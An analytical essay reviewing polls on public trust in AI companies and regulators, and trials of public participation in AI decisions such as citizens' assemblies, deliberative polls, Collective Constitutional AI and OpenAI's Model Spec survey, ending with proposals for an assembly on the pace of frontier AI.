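Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. It asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. Confidence in the government's ability "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" was slightly lower, with 5% having a great deal or quite a bit and 67% having not too much or none.

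*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this 67% was up from 62% in 2024. Democrats had also become more sceptical than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. Since the presidency changed hands between the two surveys, some people were probably judging the current administration rather than government in general. However, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

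Americans can distrust AI companies and still expect them to do useful science. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power", and 71% said they were doing so to make "scientific and medical advancements". At least 49% must therefore have said yes to both.

Confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI differs between countries. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study of 17 countries, published in February 2023, in which confidence was 45% in Britain, 47% in Japan and 49% in the United States, but 70% in India and 86% in China. These figures are old, and people in China may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that people in many of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025 were less concerned about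 AI than Americans were. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 37% trusted the United States. The United States has the most authority over the leading labs, so this low trust is a difficulty for anyone who wants Washington to act for the whole world.

### Whom people would choose

Several pollsters have asked people to choose among decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, commissioned one of the polls. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey from the same year, and Fox News polled voters in December. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*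 (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, surveyed on 10 and 11 June, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific organisations came first, then national regulators, independent scientific organisations and AI companies |
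| Vigers and Lall | Who should make the rules for AI companies? | The government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, the government 48%, each company 37% |
| Fox News | Who should oversee AI? | The tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| AI Policy Institute | Should the government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |

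The tech industry came first in the Fox News poll and fourth in the Future of Life Institute's, but the results conflict less than they seem to, because Fox News split government into three options and reported no option for scientists. States, Congress and the president together got 61%, almost the same as the government's share in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

When surveys offer scientists as an option, many people choose them, especially to test AI. Gallup respondents, who could pick more than one answer, chose independent experts as testers far more often than they chose the government. This shows confidence in experts' knowledge, not in their authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 to divide future debate about AI policy between science and the public's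 values. On average they gave 57% to science and 42% to values, so they wanted a large part of the debate to be about values, on which scientists have no special knowledge.

### Slowing down and outside approval

The most consistent finding is that Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew's February survey, 63% said it was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said too quickly, about a quarter said the pace was right and 8% said too slowly. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and this may explain why fewer people in its survey said the pace was right or too slow.

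Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked how AI companies should proceed with development. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that a further 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up.

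But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone can consistently want both a slowdown and a lead over China if China slows down too. A poll that asked whether the United States should slow down even if China doesn't would be more useful to a government that has to choose.

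Support for outside checks is even higher. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, and 22% preferred voluntary review. In the same survey, 68% chose a formal review like the one for new drugs over a lighter approach.

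These majorities are large, but the questions made it easy to agree. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" is meant to present a drawback, yet most Americans would welcome a slowdown. A delay in curing a disease they fear would be a real drawback. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas, seven in February and March and six in June and July. Medical research, in the first group, was the only area in which more people expected good than harm (57% to 16%). Most of the questions about review concerned models before release, so they don't show whether people would require approval for a model that a lab uses only internally.

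### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which Axios describes as favouring a cautious approach to AI, asked respondents about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% the standards.

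When the alternative was no rules, 63% of voters preferred a ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was rules without a ban. A campaigner and a lobbyist could each truthfully report the figure that suited them. Sampling error can't explain the 42-point gap. Many people evidently chose the ban because they disliked having no rules. The institute found a smaller effect for local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI rules.

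The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The same share supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. These results need similar care, because three days after publishing them the institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

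Quinnipiac, a university polling institute with no campaign on the issue, found less than half as much support for stopping, probably mainly because the two polls used different formats. The Future of Life Institute asked about each approach separately, so people could support both a pause and the "slow, heavily regulated" development that 73% favoured. Quinnipiac made people choose one answer, and many who might have accepted a pause chose to slow down. A year of alarming news between the polls should, if anything, have made stopping more popular. The polls agree closely on fast development, which 5% wanted "as quickly as possible" in the Future of Life Institute's poll, while 5% in Quinnipiac's wanted to speed up. The Future of Life Institute's poll is therefore good evidence that few people want AI developed as fast as possible, but weaker evidence that most want development to stop.

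### A personal say

Only 5% of Americans thought organisations that represented their interests were leading AI development, and 47% thought they were not, according to a Quinnipiac survey reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In an earlier Pew survey, from August 2024, 55% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

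Neither result shows that people want to take part in a lab's decisions. Someone who wants control over AI at work may not want to spend their free time discussing a lab's internal models, and a better regulator may be enough for someone who feels unrepresented. A pollster could find out by asking whether people would be content to be informed or consulted, or would insist on a share in the decision, and how many hours they would spend taking part.

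### What specialists think

Pew put some of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts in 2024, whom it found through AI conference programmes. They were almost as sceptical as the public. Fifty-five per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public that year. For the government's ability to regulate AI, the figures were 53% and 62%. Conference speakers are not a random sample of everyone who works on AI, but the results suggest that distrust of the companies does not come only from a poor understanding of the technology.

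Mathematical societies could survey a random sample of their members to find out cheaply what share of the profession agrees with OpenAI's critics. They could ask separately about the choice of problems, publication and access, because a mathematician who wants better citations may not object to labs working on open problems.

### What people have in mind when they answer

The Future of Life Institute's survey came closest to asking about research capabilities. Its description of superhuman AI included "making scientific discoveries far beyond what human researchers could achieve" and solving mathematical problems that people had struggled with for centuries. But the description also covered planning military campaigns and coordinating global shipping, so the answers don't show which of these abilities respondents wanted scientists or regulators to control.

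Most people probably don't think of scientific research when they hear "AI". When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction and 1% named medicine. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April and asked most of them to compare AI with professionals at scientific research. AI was rated better by 26% and worse by 39%, and 28% expected it to be better than professionals in a decade. Someone who thinks AI is bad at science has little reason to care who chooses its scientific problems. However, the labs' biggest mathematical results came later in 2026 and may have changed some minds.

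### Acceptance, rights and informed opinion

The polls are strong evidence that Americans don't accept labs' authority to set the pace alone. They don't show that Americans would accept the government's authority instead, since even fewer have confidence in it. Acceptance is also different from a right to decide. If 90% of Americans trusted a lab to choose how much risk to take, that would not give the lab a right to impose the risk on people in Nigeria.

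People's answers can also change quite a lot. Annenberg asked the same people twice, about four months apart, what impact they expected AI to have on the country. The overall result hardly moved, but the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 72% of the respondents who scored highest on a quiz about AI's abilities wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was safe or never built, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. The high scorers were also older and better educated, and either difference could explain their caution, so the gap doesn't show what everyone would think after learning more. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, by contrast, were unusually open to unrestricted development.

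The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, gives respondents background on AI and proposed rules before asking their opinion, which is a better method. But people who read a briefing on their own can't question an expert or hear how a decision would affect someone else.

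## What trials of public participation in AI decisions have shown

Since 2022, companies, universities and governments have run trials in which ordinary people discuss AI, question experts or vote on each other's ideas. Taking part may leave people better informed or less divided even if no company or government acts differently as a result. The organisers have published far more about what participants thought than about what anyone did with their answers.

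### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* gives practical advice based on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A typical assembly works like this:

1. A public authority sets a question and says what it will do with the answer.
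2. Organisers send invitations to thousands of people picked at random.
3. A second lottery fills the seats from those who accept. It is stratified, which means that each group gets its share of seats. If 35% of adults have a degree, graduates get 14 of 40 seats, however many of them volunteered.
4. Over several days, members hear and question experts who disagree with one another, as well as people whom the decision would affect.
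5. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, with a facilitator who keeps anyone from dominating, and draft recommendations.
6. The whole assembly votes on the drafts, and the authority replies.

Most people who get an invitation ignore it. The second lottery can correct for age or education, but not for things the organisers didn't measure, such as how interested people are in AI.

### Deliberative polls

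James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a sample of the population, give the participants balanced briefings, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then ask the same questions again. The poll measures how their answers change, and the participants don't have to agree.

The news can also change people's minds between the two surveys, so a good deliberative poll has a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group, deliberation accounts for about seven points of the 12-point rise.

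Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll with this design from October 2025. In it, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The national control group had 273 people and the Colorado control group had 67. Because of the small samples, the margin of error on a single answer is about seven points for the national participants and 14 for those from Colorado, so the organisers could detect only fairly large differences between the two groups.

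### Polis

Polis is a website where participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They can't reply to a statement, which prevents quarrels but also means that nobody has to answer an objection. The software then groups people who vote alike. The method can handle large numbers of participants. More than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation in 2024, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026).

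Polis finds statements that appeal across groups by multiplying the groups' agreement rates. If *p*₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, *p*₂ the share of the second, and so on, the score for *k* groups is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ. The software adjusts each rate slightly so that a handful of votes can't push a score to zero. With one group of 900 people and another of 100, two statements might compare as follows.

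| Statement | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Majority rule ranks A first because 830 people agree with it and 700 agree with B, but the score ranks B first because both groups mostly accept it.

The score gives the group of 100 as much weight as the group of 900. That protects a minority from being outvoted, but the formula doesn't account for whether the minority deserves protection. If statement A were that AI should not help employers discriminate, and the smaller group wanted to discriminate, A would still come second. A high score shows that a statement is widely acceptable, and vague statements are often the most acceptable.

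### The first trials by AI companies

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in what it called "democratic inputs to AI", and told applicants that the results would not bind the company for the time being. One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what ChatGPT should take into account when, for example, a user wants advice about an abortion.

Nearly 1,000 teams had applied for OpenAI's ten grants. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the programme, wrote in August 2026 that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done (*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). The programme did have one lasting effect inside OpenAI, which formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work.

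Anthropic went further in one respect the same year by training a model on what people had asked for. It normally trains Claude with a "constitution", a written set of principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to write principles and vote on them in Polis. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

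*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on principles from the public with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks. This is good evidence that a lab can use such principles without making a model worse, though it comes from one group of Americans and one small model.

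In March 2024, Anthropic applied one idea from the trial to a product by adding respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. But Landemore points out that Anthropic relied on a small internal team, the model itself and a few outside experts when it wrote a new constitution in January 2026.

Meta has involved more people, starting in 2022 with a forum on bullying in virtual reality that Landemore says brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. It then worked with Stanford on two deliberative polls about generative AI, which produces text and images. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues' *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers the first, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in October 2023. In the second, a year later, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how personalised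 AI agents should be, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*.

Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that talking to one another and to experts helped the 2023 participants understand the proposals and the trade-offs. Its only statement about how Meta used the findings is that the company's teams had been reviewing them because they could "help plan for future work".

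### Can an AI mediator help people agree?

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Google DeepMind researchers of whether AI could do some of a facilitator's work. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people should settle public questions by giving one another reasons.

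Each member of a small group in Britain first wrote an opinion on a question of public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree on. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose a winner by combining those rankings as if they were ballots. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote a revised one.

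The 5,734 people in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers got similar results with a sample of about 200 people chosen to represent the British population. A 56% preference is only a little better than a tie, but a machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once.

People may agree on something false, so less division doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Members also exchanged views only through the machine, so they never had to face the person they disagreed with. Because no authority had asked for the groups' opinions, the experiment could not show whether anyone would have acted on them.

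### What OpenAI did with its survey

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several difficult chatbot requests and explain their rankings. Each participant saw between five and 20 requests. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time.

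This figure depends heavily on which requests OpenAI chose, because easier or harder ones could have raised or lowered it. The model that applied the rules had also been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the rules. OpenAI acknowledged both problems.

Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describes OpenAI's response. The company clarified that its models may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. It did not adopt two other ideas that many participants supported. One was political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI thought could allow manipulation on a large scale. The other was erotica for consenting adults,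 which OpenAI accepted in principle but put off until it had better safeguards.

These reasons are sensible, and the participants had not considered the risks, because they judged each answer separately and did not deliberate. But they also had no chance to reply, because OpenAI did not show them its final proposals. OpenAI also warned that public input was less likely to change more basic rules.

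In a follow-up study reported in *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) scored new answers using the criteria that participants had written or rated. They tested the scores on 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A summary of what a crowd values can therefore predict the crowd's ranking fairly well but predict any one member's preferences poorly.

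OpenAI's staff still make the final decision on changes to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves changes. The company says public feedback has led to many changes, but it is one source of ideas among several.

### Forums and surveys beyond a single lab

In November 2025 Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefings for balance, and some also answered participants' questions.

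The participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if users had privacy safeguards and had to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. A product designer could act on these findings, but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists them without naming any product that Meta changed because of them. Stanford planned another round for 2026 with more companies.

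The Collective Intelligence Project runs a broader exercise called the Global Dialogues. It collects answers from thousands of people in more than 70 countries and lets anyone use the data, according to the project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*. Labs and governments can submit questions, and the project's *Global Dialogues* lists informing "specific decisions" about AI development among its aims. Those organisations decide whether to act on the answers.

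Anthropic has shown that a lab can consult even more people quickly. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Landemore says the interviews took a week. But Claude users can't speak for people who avoid AI or have never had access to it.

### Assemblies on AI

French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens produced 20 proposals and that the organisers also surveyed 734 residents. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* lists the University of Geneva and Demoscan as partners of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The members considered the broad question of what role AI should play in society, but universities have no authority over what American labs do.

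Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI. Ireland is a promising place for one because its assembly on abortion led to a referendum in 2018 that changed the constitution. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* says that a report from an event in Edinburgh for 99 people also called for a citizens' assembly on AI.

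Taiwan provides the best evidence that an assembly on AI can affect a decision. In 2024 fraudsters were using AI to make fake advertisements featuring well-known people. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do. It chose 447 people to mirror the population, and they deliberated online in groups of ten. Tang says members had to convince the other nine people in their group to get an idea taken up. That summer, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made online platforms check who was paying for advertisements.

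Tang convened the assembly and so is not a neutral witness, and legislators angry about scams might have passed a similar law anyway. Still, an elected body acted soon after the deliberation, as one did in Cambridge in 1977.

### How much influence participants had

The table rates each trial by what participants could count on, not by how satisfied they were.

| Trial | Subject | Known effect on a decision | Level of influence |
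|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants (2023) | Rules for chatbots | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work | Consulted |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Principles for Claude | One principle in a released model | Consulted |
| Meta's forums on generative AI (2023 and 2024) | Chatbots and agents | Meta reviewed the 2023 findings | Consulted |
| Habermas Machine (2024) | British public policy | No decision was at stake | None |
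| Taiwan's assembly (2024) | Scam advertisements | A law soon afterwards | Consulted, probably with much effect |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey (2025) | How models answer users | One rule clarified, two popular ideas not adopted | Consulted, with some reasons given |
| Stanford's industry-wide forum (2025) | AI agents | Companies have named none | Consulted |
| Swiss assembly (2025) | AI in society | 20 proposals, but no lab involved | Consulted at most |
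| Global Dialogues (continuing) | Views and hopes about AI | Depends on the organisations that use the data | Consulted at most |

No participants shared a decision with a lab or had a right to a reasoned answer from one. OpenAI came closest to this when it explained why it had not adopted two ideas, but it was not required to explain.

The labs also asked about a narrow range of subjects. They asked how released products should behave, but not how fast to develop more capable models, how to use internal models or which scientific problems to work on. The wording sometimes assumed an answer to a larger question. In 2024 Meta asked, "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?" Someone who thought agents should not do this at all would have had to object to the question itself.

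### Is it publicity?

Critics can reasonably suspect that companies run these trials mainly to look democratic, since a company chooses the question, gets credit for asking it and remains free to ignore the answer. Arnstein made the same complaint about city officials in 1969. In essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam looked at government websites in the United States and Singapore. They warned that online participation can produce plenty of engagement without real influence unless an institution commits to using the results.

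Some of the evidence supports the suspicion. Stanford said the forum on AI agents put "everyday people at the center of decisions", but the companies have not identified a decision that the participants changed. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", and companies need to change little after a consultation that confirms what they already wanted to sell.

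After its second forum on generative AI, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Stanford also arranged calls to tell past participants what their input had led to. Those are good responses to the criticism, but Meta's later page on AI agents suggests that the company still finds it easier to publish what people wanted than what it did in response.

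Other evidence suggests that the trials were more than publicity. OpenAI published two popular ideas that it had declined to adopt and released the data for others to check, which a company interested only in publicity probably would not have done. Anthropic could have praised its experiment without changing Claude, but it added a principle on disability rights that came from the public to a model that people used.

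These changes were real, but no lab is known to have given up revenue, delayed a model or dropped a project because participants in these trials asked it to. The trials can accurately be called consultation, and the charge of publicity is fair when the labs or their partners describe them as something more. A company could answer much of that charge by announcing beforehand which decision a trial will inform and what it plans to do if nobody takes part, so that people can compare the plan with what happened.

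### A public say on the pace of development

Landemore has made two proposals that go well beyond product design. In the August essay, she asked AI companies to use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months about what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. People would then deliberate with one another online, and national assemblies and a global one would follow, each of which could revise the earlier results.

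The first stage would be fast, but the labs would be running a consultation about themselves. Landemore concedes that the labs' models do not summarise neutrally. She cites an Economist comparison of 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But that correction took more than a century, and labs might act on a flawed first draft within a year.

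In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of labs and governments, to deal with the pace of AI development. They compare the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They all prefer a share of the stag and leave only if they fear that others will leave first. Similarly, labs and countries might all prefer a safe pace but race because they don't trust their rivals. They need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Evaluators hired by the labs can't be that witness for a rival government.

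The argument depends on what the competitors want. A government that would rather dominate AI than share a safer world will keep racing even if it trusts everyone else, and reassurance from an assembly won't stop it. Citizens could help decide what pace is acceptable, but they can't verify training runs themselves, so they would depend on inspectors to find out whether labs were keeping to that pace.

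### What a trial on research capabilities would need

No lab has yet tried public participation in decisions about its research capabilities. A useful trial would need a more specific question than whether AI should slow down, because a lab could claim that almost anything it did was consistent with the answer to that. One suitable question is how long a lab should wait before it uses a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic waits 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Participants could hear what evaluators can discover in two weeks and in three months, and what patients might lose if a delay also held up medical research. They would then recommend a number of days and the tests to require during the wait.

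Members would also need facts that labs keep secret, such as how much an internal model speeds up research. Showing these to 100 people would be risky, but a summary edited by the lab would not be good enough. One compromise is for independent evaluators to write the summary and for five members, drawn by lot, to read the full evidence and tell the others whether the summary is fair. The five would have to sign confidentiality agreements and, because Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, avoid trading on what they learned.

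Deliberating as slowly as the Cambridge board did would take too long for each new model. An August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests that an assembly could set limits before an emergency and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Members could take several months to set the waiting period and the conditions for changing it. A smaller group of members could then meet within days if a lab asked for an exception.

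An assembly's members should come from many countries. If it allocated 100 seats by population, India would get about 18, China 17, the United States four and Nigeria three. A global assembly on climate change did something similar in 2021, bringing together 100 people from 49 countries, chosen by lot, with interpreters. OpenAI's survey required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world's people.

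A global assembly would have trouble getting access to labs' secrets. The US government would be very unlikely to let 17 people from China read an American lab's confidential research, and the Chinese government would feel the same about its own labs. The best solution is probably for the assembly to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a lab must produce, and for inspectors cleared by both governments to judge whether a particular lab has produced it. Most members would lack some facts, but they don't need to know a model's design to say how much danger they would accept in return for earlier cures.

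Finally, the lab must have a duty to respond. It could promise to answer each recommendation in writing within 30 days and to give reasons for any refusal, but a promise alone may not be enough. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron told 150 members of a French citizens' assembly on climate change that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. A lab could strengthen its promise by writing it into the safety framework that California requires it to publish and follow. The state's attorney general might then be able to sue if the lab broke the promise, although the lab could still amend the framework.

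Somebody other than the lab should choose the organisers and the briefings, even if the lab pays. The organisers should also survey a control group to find out whether deliberation changed people's minds. All this would be expensive. Himmelreich's objection to the cost of participation would be strong if a lab wanted an assembly for every decision, but it is weaker for a rule that would apply to every new model.

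A lab could start more easily by setting aside $10 million of computing and letting an assembly divide it among fields of science, with experts explaining what each field might achieve. This would put into practice the discussion about the aims of research that Kitcher imagined. The members would not need access to secrets and could take their time. If they chose malaria and the lab used the computing to study prime numbers, anyone could see that it had ignored them.
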